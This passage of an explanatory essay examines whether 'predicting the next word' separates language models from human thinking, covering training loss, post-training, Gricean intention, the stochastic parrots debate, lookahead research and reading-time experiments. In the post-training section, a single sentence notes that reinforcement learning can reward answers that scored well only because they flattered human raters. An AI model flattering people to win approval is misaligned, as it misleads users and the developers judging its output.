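# Next-word prediction in language models and in human thinking, and what intentionality would add

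## What "predicting the next word" and "intentionality" mean

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such models. People often say the models are "just predicting the next word", usually to dismiss them as programs that make good guesses about text but have no thoughts. A common reply is that human beings do much the same. Whether either remark is right depends on what "predicting the next word" covers, and on what a person might have that a predictor lacks. Philosophers often discuss what might be missing in terms of intentionality, a word with two quite different meanings in this debate.

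### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives "apple" as an example of a single token, and the sequence "un", "believ", "able" as an example of pieces. The full list of tokens, called the vocabulary, is fixed before training starts.

Given some text, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to 1. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The capital of Germany is". For a similar prompt, "The capital of Spain is", a decent model might assign 0.9 to "Madrid" and spread the other 0.1 over "a", "located", "Barcelona" and many thousands of less likely tokens (these figures are invented). The model returns only this list of probabilities, not a sentence.

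To choose the next token, a second, much simpler program draws one at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The input is now "The capital of Spain is Madrid", and most of the probability will probably fall on a full stop or a comma. This repeats until the program draws a special token that marks the end. Engineers call this sampling, and whoever runs the model decides how to do it. Always taking the most probable token gives predictable text. A setting called temperature concentrates the probability on the likeliest tokens or spreads it more evenly before the draw. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples people see, because a chatbot's bland voice usually comes from cautious sampling and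 from choices made by the company selling it.

The model uses all the text so far at every step, although "next word" can also suggest that it looks only at the last word or two. According to the blog essay *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, these inputs are usually tens of thousands of tokens long in training, and sometimes up to a million.

### What training rewards

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) traces next-word prediction to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who studied the statistics of language in work from 1948 and 1951. Developers now gather an enormous body of existing text and cut it into pairs, each made of a stretch of text and the token that followed it. "The cat sat on the mat" yields "The" paired with "cat", "The cat" paired with "sat", and so on. The model produces its distribution for each stretch, and the training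 procedure calculates a penalty, called the loss, from the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the penalty would have been slightly smaller, and repeats this process tens of trillions of times.

The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose the text continues "The capital of Spain is Madrid". If the model gave "Madrid" 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11. If it gave "Madrid" only 0.01, the loss is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6, over forty times as much. Full confidence in the right token costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. For a text of $K$ tokens, the formula in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) comes to

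$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p(x_k \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{k-1}),$$

where $x_k$ is the $k$-th token and $p$ is the probability the model gave it after seeing everything before it.

Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, this sum is also the negative natural logarithm of the whole string's probability. If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, the probability of the string is their product, 0.09. The three losses are 0.69, 0.11 and 1.61, which add up to 2.41, and −ln 0.09 is also 2.41. A model that assigns probabilities to next tokens therefore assigns a probability to every possible sentence and every possible book. Predicting one token at a time divides that calculation into steps without limiting how far apart two related words in the text can be.

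The formula also shows that this training rewards matching the text, whether or not the text is informative or true. Imagine that nine in ten documents continue the sentence about Spain with "Madrid" and one in ten with "a" (as in "a lively city"). The average loss is lowest, about 0.33, when the model gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A model that assigned 0.99 to "Madrid" and 0.01 to "a" would have a higher loss, about 0.47, although "Madrid" is the informative answer. If the documents all named Barcelona, training would push the model towards "Barcelona".

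A model with only this training is called a base model, and it may continue a question instead of answering it. Kelsey Piper (2026), in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, an early and weak OpenAI model, which continued it as a sentence about "the first president ever to resign under fire in his final year". Questions in existing text are often followed by something other than their answers. But the layout of the text matters a good deal. When researchers prompted GPT-3, a much larger successor, with a question about a Russian mercenary group, it would continue in question-and-answer form.

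Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of instructions with good responses, and it learns to carry out instructions. They then use reinforcement learning, which doesn't compare the model's output with existing text. Instead, the model writes a whole answer, which is scored by a measure of which answers human raters prefer or by an automatic check that a sum is correct or a program runs. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score applies to the whole answer, with no "correct next token" at any point. As Lin stresses, these changes go into the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so post-training alters the text predictor itself rather than adding a separate filter.

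### Three claims in one phrase

"It predicts the next word" can mean at least three things, and people who argue over it are often defending different claims.

"Predicting the next word" can describe how a model was trained, meaning that developers rewarded good guesses at the next token of existing text. This is true of base models, but the assistants people use now were also trained in other ways.

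"Predicting the next word" can be a claim about output, that the model produces text by repeatedly returning a distribution over the next token. Nearly all current chatbots do this, post-trained or not. (Diffusion models, which don't write strictly in order, are an uncommon exception.) Lin points out that the claim stays true even when a program around the model turns its text into actions such as database searches and feeds the results back in, because each call to the model still ends in a distribution over tokens. But "predict" is a loose word for this after reinforcement learning. When a base model gives "Madrid" a probability of 0.9, that number is a forecast of what a document will contain. After post-training, there may be no document to forecast, and the 0.9 is only how often the sampler will pick that word.

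The phrase can also be a claim about what sort of computation produces the distribution. Used this way, it suggests something shallow, a tally of which words tend to follow which. Older language models called n-gram models did work like that. They predicted the next word from only the last few words, usually no more than five. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay that breaks the dismissal of language models into separate theses, starts with a similar claim, that a modern model is a Markov chain, which has fixed odds for the next symbol given the recent ones.

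A language model's training and output don't show how it computes its predictions. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* gives the example of "Nine plus nine makes", after which a good predictor assigns a high probability to "eighteen". The model could have memorized that string of words, or it could be adding the numbers. The training pair and the output word are the same either way. To find out which it did, someone has to test it on sums that no training document contains or examine its internal computations.

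A quarrel around Piper's article shows how easily the claims slide into one another. She was answering the journalist Tyler Austin Harper, who had written that models produce text without thinking, by "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". That is a claim about the inside. Piper replied mostly with facts about training, and concluded that today's chatbots are not simply next-token predictors. A reader then objected underneath that all language models at every stage are next-token predictors, since post-training only shifts the predictions. As a claim about output, the reader's point is correct. It gives Harper no support on thinking, though, and the facts about post-training don't refute him on thinking either. (How much work the word "just" does in such exchanges is a separate argument.)

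The same three claims apply to people, so "humans do it too" is equally ambiguous. It could be about how people learn, how they produce speech, or what happens in their heads. The second is true in a weak sense, because everyone has to say the beginning of a sentence before the end. The comparison also depends on the activity. A base model performs the same operation whether it is predicting how someone else's text continues or writing its own. It produces the same distribution in both cases, and the only difference is whether anyone samples from it. For a person, listening to a friend, talking, and silently working out a route home are three different activities, and we can infer little about the other two from evidence of prediction during listening alone.

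### Aboutness and intention

In philosophy, intentionality, or "aboutness", is the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a fear of spiders is about spiders. A thought can also be about something that does not exist, as when a child thinks about Father Christmas. The German philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano, who brought the notion into modern philosophy in 1874, thought that it separates minds from everything physical.

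Intentionality, or aboutness, is easily confused with intention, which is being set on doing something, such as buying milk. A belief that it is raining is about something but involves no intention. Intending to buy milk requires a state that is about milk, but many states about milk involve no intention. So if a model had states that were about the world, it would not follow that it meant anything by its words or wanted anything.

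The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk because the people who write and read the list use it that way. Philosophers call this derived aboutness. The same marks left by a leaking pen would not be about anything. The shopper's thought that there is no milk in the house seems to have original aboutness, meaning that it is about milk without anyone having to interpret it. Some philosophers doubt that even human thoughts have original aboutness in any deep sense, and hold that a creature has whatever beliefs best explain its behaviour.

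When a chatbot prints "Madrid", the word is about Madrid, at least in the way that the word on the shopping list is about milk, because English speakers use it for that city. That doesn't settle the dispute about language models, which is over whether anything in the model is about Madrid independently of the people who read its output.

Intentions come in more than one kind too, and two of them matter here. A communicative intention is what a speaker has when she means something by what she says. The standard account comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice, in his 1957 essay "Meaning" and later papers. Suppose Ann says to Ben, "The milk is off." On Grice's account she means it if she speaks with these intentions:

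1. She intends Ben to come to believe that the milk is off.
2. She intends Ben to recognise that she intends this.
3. She intends that recognition to be part of his reason for believing it.

The later steps rule out cases where Ann gets Ben to form the belief without telling him. She might leave the open bottle where he will smell it. She wants him to form the belief, but she doesn't want him to notice that she wants this, and she hasn't told him anything. Or she might openly hold the bottle under his nose. He can then see what she is doing, but the smell would have convinced him anyway, so he doesn't believe it because of her intention. Ben's belief depends on seeing what she is trying to get across, and on trusting her, only when she says the words.

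This requires a speaker to have a view of what is in the hearer's mind and an intention that is partly about itself. A parrot that squawks "The milk is off" has neither, even if the milk is off and Ben is glad of the warning.

A future-directed intention needs no hearer. On Monday, Ann decides to go to the dentist on Thursday. She then turns down a Thursday lunch, looks up the bus, and doesn't reconsider the decision every morning. Her commitment lasts, and it shapes what she considers in the meantime. Michael Bratman's theory of plans starts from cases like this. A communicative intention can last only a second, as when somebody shouts "Mind the step!" without any longer-term plan. A person can also plan a surprise party for weeks while keeping it secret. A system might therefore have either kind of intention without the other.

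### Where the slogan and the retort come from

The best-known image for the dismissal, the "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper presented in March 2021, before ChatGPT existed. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021) described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine and "without any reference to meaning". Much of the paper also covers the cost of training, biased data and the harm that synthetic text can do. Lin remarks that the phrase was shorthand for this wider critique and became a general theory of language models only when people took it out of that context.

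When Bender and colleagues wrote "without any reference to meaning", they were denying aboutness. They also denied that the system has communicative intent, or any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. They argued that the training data never involved sharing thoughts with a listener and that the machine has no ability to do so. In their view, the sense a reader finds in the output comes from the reader, who can't help treating fluent language as somebody's attempt to say something. In a footnote, they anticipated the reply that a model can be steered towards a style or a topic. They wrote that steering does not give it communicative intent, and that one way to tell the difference is to ask whether the system, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the truth of the output. This test differs from Grice's, because a company can be answerable for its chatbot's statements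 even if nothing in the chatbot intends anybody to believe them.

People disagree about how far the argument applies today. *Stochastic Parrots* defined its target as systems "trained on string prediction tasks". The blog post *polly wants a better argument* objects that this definition covers base models, and that the leading systems stopped being base models years ago. This is a fair objection to anyone who quotes the 2021 paper to judge a current assistant, but it leaves open whether post-training supplies what was missing.

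The most famous use of the retort came on 4 December 2022, four days after the release of ChatGPT, when OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman posted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Elizabeth Weil (2023) reported the post in *You Are Not a Parrot*, a magazine profile of Bender. Bender told Weil that she ran into the retort ridiculously often. She said people want so badly to believe the models are intelligent that they take themselves as the point of reference and "devalue that to match what the language model can do". Neither remark settles much, because Altman's was a one-line joke with no evidence and Bender's mostly explained why people say such things. Her explanation could be accurate even if what they say is true.

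A more recent and more substantive version of the comparison is the blogger Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). It appeals to predictive coding, a neuroscience theory on which the brain learns by constantly guessing its next sensory input and correcting itself when the guess is wrong. Alexander calls this a very close but inexact analogue of next-token training. He argues that people and models are both predictors at one level, and that both do other things, such as ordinary arithmetic, at other levels. Even if predictive coding is correct, it is a theory of how people learn and doesn't show that a person in mid-sentence is sampling from a distribution over words.

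The first question is whether "it predicts the next word" distinguishes language models from people at all, once we specify whether the claim is about training, output or inner workings, and whether the person is listening, speaking or thinking. If it doesn't, the second question is what would. Possible answers are states that are about the world in their own right, an intention to communicate something to a hearer, and commitments that last beyond the sentence.

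## Does being trained to predict make a system only a predictor?

The usual argument against language models infers that they don't think from the fact that they predict the next word. This inference needs a further premise, that nothing which predicts words can also think, and people rarely argue for it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this inference the "Redescription Fallacy". A low-level description of a system can be true without ruling out a higher-level one. For example, a piano is a collection of hammers striking strings and still produces harmony, and a brain is a collection of firing neurons and still thinks.

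The inference would be valid if somebody could show that a system built that way can't do the thing in question. This is sometimes possible. An n-gram model that sees only the last four words can't reliably make a verb agree with a subject ten words back, however much it is trained. But a modern language model sees the whole text, and a basic rule of probability prevents any similar proof about writing one word at a time.

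### A plan and a lottery can produce the same text

The chain rule turns the probability of any string of words into a product of one-word probabilities, each of which takes account of all the words before it:

$$P(w_1, \ldots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

Suppose Ann buys one piece of fruit every day. She decides which fruit before she speaks, and says "I'll have an apple" on 60% of days and "I'll have a pear" on the other 40%. Anyone who knows those two figures can work out a table of next-word probabilities. Each word's entry is the total probability of the sentences that begin with the text so far followed by that word, divided by the total probability of the sentences that begin with the text so far.

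| Text so far | Next word | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | I'll | 1 |
| I'll | have | 1 |
| I'll have | an | 0.6 |
| I'll have | a | 0.4 |
| I'll have an | apple | 1 |
| I'll have a | pear | 1 |

A lottery that draws one word at a time from this table would produce the apple sentence with probability 1 × 1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and the pear sentence with probability 0.4, exactly as Ann does. No statistical test could distinguish Ann's transcripts from the lottery's, however many years they covered. But Ann chooses the fruit first, which determines the article, while the lottery draws "an" or "a" first, which determines the fruit.

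Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) state in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that for every probability distribution over sequences, there is a next-token predictor that reproduces it. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) stresses that a sequence's probability can also be calculated in orders other than left to right. For example, a table could start with the last word, "apple" at 0.6 or "pear" at 0.4, and then fill in the article with certainty. So we can't tell whether a text was planned from its coming out one word at a time or from how well constructed it is.

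The chain rule guarantees only that a correct table exists. Ann's table has six rows, but the table for ordinary English would be too large to store. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible strings of just twenty tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A model therefore has to compute each entry when it needs it. The 0.6 for "an" also depends on how the sentence is likely to end, and a system that gets such entries right must get that information from somewhere, as the lottery got it from Ann. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) mentions a way to provide it deliberately, by training one model to score whole sequences and then training a second, word-by-word model to imitate it. A language model might search ahead, or it might use rules of thumb that are usually right, and the chain rule is compatible with either.

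One difference between Ann and a language model does follow from how the model runs. Its probabilities come from a fixed calculation on the text so far, and chance enters only afterwards, when the sampler draws a token. By the time Ann has said "I'll have", she may already have settled on the apple on a whim, without her words showing it. A model that gives "an" a probability of 0.6 at that point can't already have made a hidden random choice of the apple. It may have worked out both endings in detail, but which one it produces depends on the draw. This difference matters less where the earlier text almost determines the ending, because a model could then have the ending ready before it produces any of it. A model that writes notes before it answers can also record a choice there, such as "go for the apple".

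Critics who accept the chain rule often object that errors accumulate, an argument that Bachmann and Nagarajan trace to the AI researcher Yann LeCun among others. If a model gets each token wrong with probability 0.01, the chance of at least one mistake in 200 tokens is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, a little over 0.86. They reply that this describes a failure to carry out a plan, and that the model may still have learned the plan. A program around the model could check for mistakes and go back to fix them. The calculation also assumes that only one answer is acceptable, but in ordinary prose an odd choice of word rarely spoils the whole text.

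### What training selects for and what it produces

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that calling a system only a predictor because it was trained to predict confuses levels of optimisation. Evolution selected human genes for survival and reproduction. Genes can't hold what varies between people and cultures, such as the vocabulary of a native language or the look of one's mother's face. The genome is also too small for much that it could in theory hold, such as how to walk. So evolution supplied ways of learning instead, and Alexander thinks the most powerful is predicting the next sensation. This learning then built whatever goes on in a person's head during a sum. For a language model, a company takes the place of evolution, and next-token training takes the place of learning from the senses. That training builds whatever goes on inside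 the model during the same sum.

Evolution shaped the human brain by rewarding reproduction, but someone using that brain to work on a maths problem isn't thinking about sex, and a monk can use it to take a vow of celibacy. Similarly, a child may learn to add partly because only addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but an adult who later adds up a bill isn't predicting what a teacher will say. Alexander admits that this account of how children learn to add is an oversimplification.

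The monk is enough to sink the inference. A process can select a system for one thing and produce a system that does something else, and this would hold even if the neuroscience of prediction turned out to be wrong. But Alexander also writes that the products of this learning, in people and AIs alike, look like "good, normal thinking", and his levels can't get him that far. Evolution produced the liver too. We have other grounds for believing that the monk thinks, and for a model those grounds would have to come from its behaviour or its insides. (Alexander does cite one finding of the latter sort, on how Claude keeps track of its position in a line of text.)

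A bolder argument is that predicting some text requires reasoning. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a new question and the professor thinks silently before answering. It argues that predicting the answer means predicting the silent thoughts, so an AI that could do this the first time the answer ever appeared would have to be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. This conditional claim is hard to fault if "reason" means arriving at correct answers to new questions. But it doesn't apply to every model with a low training loss, because a model can lower its loss a good deal by getting the professor's vocabulary and habitual hedges right while getting the physics wrong.

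In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, the philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) ask why people who call a language model just a next-word predictor don't go further and call it just a device for multiplying arrays of numbers. They answer that training shaped the multiplication to predict words, so predicting words became the model's function. Later training shapes the model to answer questions and give advice, so by the same standard these become its functions too.

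They compare Play-Doh with WD-40. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but children played with it, and the manufacturer added colours and moulds until it really was a toy. WD-40's makers designed it to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company seems never to have reworked the basic product for that use, so on this view it is still just a water displacer. A post-trained assistant is like Play-Doh. A base model that somebody coaxes into answering questions looks more like WD-40, so this argument depends on post-training.

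Their other argument draws on the "gene's-eye view" that George Williams and Richard Dawkins made famous, which treats genes as the only units of natural selection. One problem with this view is that some genetic elements spread by copying themselves at the expense of the genome they belong to, so biologists have to look at selection on both the element and the whole genome. The philosopher of biology David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, which get copied, from interactors, which interact with the world and so determine which replicators succeed. Grzankowski and his co-authors think that people who look only at next-token prediction make a similar mistake, because they explain how a text gets assembled but leave out how its sentences and paragraphs are organised.

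Suppose one model is trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. The baseball model can list the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but is little help with whisking an egg. Both models predict the next token, so that fact can't explain the difference between them. An explanation has to include what each model has learned about how words and topics go together.

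This is a good argument against "just", at least if "just" means there is nothing further to explain. It doesn't show that language models think, since a pocket calculator also needs an explanation above the level of its transistors, and Grzankowski and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether language models are sensitive to meaning. Part of their comparison with biology also fits badly. They describe next-token training as a kind of reinforcement learning in which a model tries a token at random and repeats what succeeds, much as successful variants spread through a population. That description suits post-training better than ordinary next-token training, which involves no such trials because the procedure already has the correct token and adjusts the model to make it more likely.

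### How later words train earlier computation

Even training on next-token prediction shapes a model's computation to help predict tokens much later in the text. At each position in a text, the model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it can use at later positions. Suppose a story begins with a vicar locking the cellar, and 400 tokens later the police need to know who has the key. The prediction at that point can use what the model computed at the word "locking". If the prediction is poor, training adjusts the weights so that the computation at "locking" would have been more useful.

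Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this out. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ the weights as the model uses them at position $i$. (The weights are really the same at every position. Labelling them separately just keeps track of where a change has its effect.) The gradient, which is the direction in which training moves the weights, comes to

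$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j .$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve each position's prediction of its own next token. The terms with $j > i$ change the computation at position $i$ to improve a later prediction. A text with 1,000 predictions has 1,000 terms with $j = i$ and 499,500 with $j > i$, though many of the latter may be tiny.

Training therefore rewards preparation, but much of that preparation might be a by-product of computing what is useful now. Wu and colleagues distinguish "pre-caching", where a model computes something that is useless now because it will help later, from "breadcrumbs", where what helps now also happens to help later. To tell these apart, they trained "myopic" models with all the $j > i$ terms removed. They first used an artificial number task designed to be very hard to solve without doing some of the work in advance.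 Ordinary models reached losses below 0.1, while the myopic models stayed between 0.97 and 1.26. A model that always answers zero scores 1.26.

On real text the gap was much smaller. A small GPT-2 had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that couldn't read earlier positions. Myopic training thus kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models mostly leave breadcrumbs, but they found that pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion weights. Their training texts were only 64 tokens long, and today's leading models are far larger, so the GPT-2 figure is a poor guide to those models. Storing something useful for later is also much less than choosing a word in advance, and detecting such a choice takes experiments inside larger models.

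Training can also fail to teach a model to look ahead, even when looking ahead is rewarded. In training, a model predicts each token given the correct earlier tokens, and Bachmann and Nagarajan built a puzzle in which this is a disadvantage. Several roads lead out from a hub, each through a string of towns. The model gets a list of the road segments, the hub and a destination, and must write out the route. The puzzle is easy to solve by tracing the road back from the destination. But once the model has been given the first town in training, it can find nearly every later one by looking up the segment that starts where the last one ended, without regard for the destination. Only the first choice is hard, and because the other steps are so easy, training gives the model too little help in learning to make it. Two quite different kinds of neural network trained on these puzzles failed on new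 ones of the same sort.

In some settings, Bachmann and Nagarajan avoided the failure by training the model to predict several tokens at once without seeing the answer so far. This points to the way the model learned as the cause, since a correct route is easy to write one town at a time.

### Predictions that change what comes next

Predictive coding, the theory Alexander relies on, belongs to a family of theories called predictive processing. *Narrative as active inference* explains that, according to these theories, the brain saves effort because it doesn't need to process correctly predicted sensations any further and can concentrate on the errors.

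A version called active inference adds action. When a prediction and a sensation disagree, an organism can revise the prediction or act to make it come true. *Active inference goes to school* gives the example of body temperature, which a human "expects" to be about 37°C. When somebody feels cold and puts on a jumper, the theory treats this as reducing a prediction error, while most people would say that the person wanted to be warm.

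*Generating meaning*, by Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, including the philosopher Andy Clark and the neuroscientist Karl Friston, gives the best case for a contrast between brains and AI that survives the arguments above. They argue that brains and generative AI both use models that generate predictions, but that AI systems acquire theirs passively. An organism has to predict and control how its actions will change what it senses, so it is always intervening in the world and testing its model. They consider this essential to genuine understanding.

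Someone who has only watched barometers can forecast storms quite well from a falling needle. Someone who pushes the needle down by hand and gets sunshine also learns that the needle doesn't cause the weather. A base model in training only observes. Its next input is always text that someone else wrote, never its own output. But that text includes reports from people who did push needles down, and most of us also learned about barometers second-hand.

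Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, answer Pezzulo's group directly. They count a model's outputs as actions, since people carry out plans that a chatbot wrote and its text ends up on web pages. They think a model lacks fast feedback on its actions. Most effects of its output never reach the training data, and those that do are used to train a successor that may be a year away. They regard this as a difference of degree, which would shrink if developers trained models on their own conversations or updated them continuously.

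Post-training already supplies some of what was missing. The education writer Stephen Downes (not the philosopher mentioned above) relays Garrin McGoldrick's comparison of two chess programs. One predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. *Decoding Chess Mastery* (2024) examines a real program of this kind, which has the design of a small GPT-2 and learned only to predict the next token in records of chess games. McGoldrick's other program picks the move most likely to win, and learns from its own games as well as grandmasters' games. He thinks it would be strange to call that one a next-move predictor.

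In a position where seven out of ten grandmasters take a pawn and lose because of it, the copying program does best in training by giving that move a probability of 0.7. The other program tries the move, loses, and ends up giving it a probability near zero. Both programs take in a position and return probabilities for the next move, so again we can't distinguish them by the form of their output. A language model can also be read either way, as predicting the next word or as choosing it. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) notes that any model that writes symbol by symbol is also a policy, a rule for choosing actions, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next symbol.

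A base model is like the copying program. Reinforcement learning makes it more like the other program, because the model now learns from text it wrote and how that text scored. The strength of the comparison depends on what the score measures. A proof that passes an automatic check is like a won game, but an answer that human raters like may have scored well only because it flattered them.

A model that uses tools also gets feedback during a task, because the results of its actions become part of its next input. Lin reports that a language model that could query online databases scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. But whereas a person who burns a hand on a pan learns from it immediately, a model's weights don't change unless someone later trains it on the record of the task. Without that training, the results are available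 to the model only while they remain in its input.

According to Kulveit and his co-authors, Pezzulo's group hold that bodily experience gives organisms "a sense of mattering". An animal dies if it controls its temperature badly, while losing a game doesn't threaten a chess program's existence. Whether a training score could ever make anything matter to a model is a question about desires, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the model predicts words.

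The contrast between active and passive learning also doesn't settle what a system is doing at a given moment. A chess player lying in the dark and working out a move in her head is thinking, even though she isn't acting on the world. Pezzulo's group could reply that she is drawing on a lifetime of handling things, but their contrast would then be about how she acquired the ability.

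## Experiments on listeners and readers: how far people predict words

A base model in training is always in the position of a listener, because the next word is always someone else's. So if people are next-word predictors in any strong sense, it should show when they listen or read. Someone who hears "Since it was raining, I took my" will probably think of an umbrella before the speaker mentions one. Psychologists want to know how often people make such predictions in ordinary language, and whether they make them when nobody has asked them to guess.

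### Guessing the next word on purpose

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, asked fifty people to predict each of the 5,113 words in the transcript of a half-hour podcast. Participants saw ten words at a time, typed a guess at the next one, saw the right answer and moved on by one word. On average they were right 28% of the time, while answering "the" every time would have scored 6%. For about 600 of the words, more than 70% of the participants guessed correctly.

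Words that were easy for people to predict also tended to be easy for GPT-2. After a photographer "threw down some cookies to try to entice the", GPT-2 gave "monkeys" a probability of 0.82, and "monkeys" was also the most popular human guess. Across the podcast, the share of people who guessed a word had a correlation of 0.79 with GPT-2's probability for it, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation fell to 0.46 when GPT-2 was given only the last two words, and rose with more context up to about 100 words, so people were evidently using much more than the last word or two.

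The average participant predicted words less accurately than GPT-2, but the most popular guess among the fifty participants was about as accurate as GPT-2's best guess. Goldstein and colleagues' breakdown implies that the most popular guess was right for about 37% of the words and GPT-2's for 36%.

GPT-2 is a weak model, and larger ones predict text far better than people do. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, ran a similar game at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, with random passages from the web. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% on the same material, and a model with only 125 million weights beat every participant. Practice hardly helped, since the seven people who made over 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. Part of the gap may have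 arisen because people had to guess tokens, which are sometimes odd fragments of words. The gap was considerably smaller on tokens that were whole words.

A single best guess leaves out most of what a model's training rewards, which is the whole list of probabilities. Researchers often measure this with perplexity, the number $e$ raised to the power of the average loss. A predictor with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as somebody choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for every word, so Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to compare two candidate tokens at a time. Because a person's probabilities must add up to 1, enough comparisons will recover them:

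$$\frac{1}{h(y)} = \sum_{x} \frac{h(x)}{h(y)}$$

Here $h(y)$ is the person's probability for the token $y$ that came next, and the sum runs over every token $x$ in the vocabulary. Suppose only "tea", "coffee" and "milk" could come next, and a reader thinks tea is twice as likely as coffee and milk is as likely as coffee. The sum for coffee is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so her probability for coffee is 1/4. To avoid tens of thousands of comparisons per passage, the researchers drew likely alternatives from the smallest GPT-2 and corrected for that selection.

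People scored worse than that small GPT-2. This second experiment is weaker evidence than the first because people who are bad at expressing their hunches as numbers get lower scores. It also covered only 120 passages, and some players found the scoring hard to follow.

People write much better than GPT-2 but are worse at predicting text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that the tasks differ because a writer needs to find only one reasonable way to go on, while a predictor has to weigh all the ways an unknown author might go on, including that author's spelling, pet phrases and taste in proper names. This is a problem for the reply that people just predict the next word too, because if we spoke by sampling from the predictions we make in these games, we would expect our sentences to be worse than GPT-2's.

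A defender of the reply could say that deliberate guessing is a poor measure of how well the brain predicts automatically. A footballer can run to where the ball will land without being able to mark the spot on a map beforehand. To test whether the brain does this with words, researchers need signs of prediction in people who are only reading or listening.

### Slowing down at surprising words

Readers spend longer on words that are hard to predict. Experimenters measure this by tracking readers' eye movements or by having people press a key to reveal each word. They compare the reading times with each word's surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of its probability, the same quantity as a language model's loss on that word. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) cites large-scale evidence, from Shain and colleagues in 2024, that reading time rises linearly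 with surprisal. Halving a word's probability would then add the same amount of time whether it fell from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.02 to 0.01.

Different kinds of prediction would give this line different shapes. If readers guessed one word in advance and saved a fixed amount of time when they were right, the average saving would be proportional to the word's probability, and a drop from 0.8 to 0.4 would slow reading forty times as much as a drop from 0.02 to 0.01. A straight line in surprisal fits better with graded expectations over many words, including very unlikely ones. The question is still open, because a 2021 paper by Brothers and Kuperberg, cited by Nair and Phillips (2026) in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, argued that the effect follows the probability and not its logarithm.

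For some years, the better a language model predicted text, the better its surprisal matched human reading times. According to Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, studies from about 2022 onwards found that the match got worse as models became more accurate. Text is much more predictable to newer models than to human readers.

Oh and Linzen attribute this to memory. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by age twelve, while Llama 3's developers trained it on as many as 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. A model trained on that much text is likely to expect "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but many readers are not. Models can also retrieve the preceding text almost perfectly. If a passage occurs twice, a model may give each word of the second copy a probability close to 1, but people speed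 up much less than those probabilities would predict. People also have great difficulty with "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, while model probabilities predict only mild difficulty.

Human predictions also seem to be vaguer. Oh and Linzen expect that a reader who doesn't know where Elvis was born will still find any plausible city somewhat predictable. *Neural Networks for Semantic and Syntactic Prediction and Visual-Motor Statistical Learning*, a study of readers with and without dyslexia, reports that fewer than 5% of content words (nouns, main verbs and the like) in connected text are predictable from the preceding text. But readers can reliably predict the type of meaning and the part of speech. After "I took my", they expect a noun, and if rain has been mentioned, they expect something that keeps them dry. The 28% in the podcast experiment is higher partly because it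 includes words such as "the" and "of".

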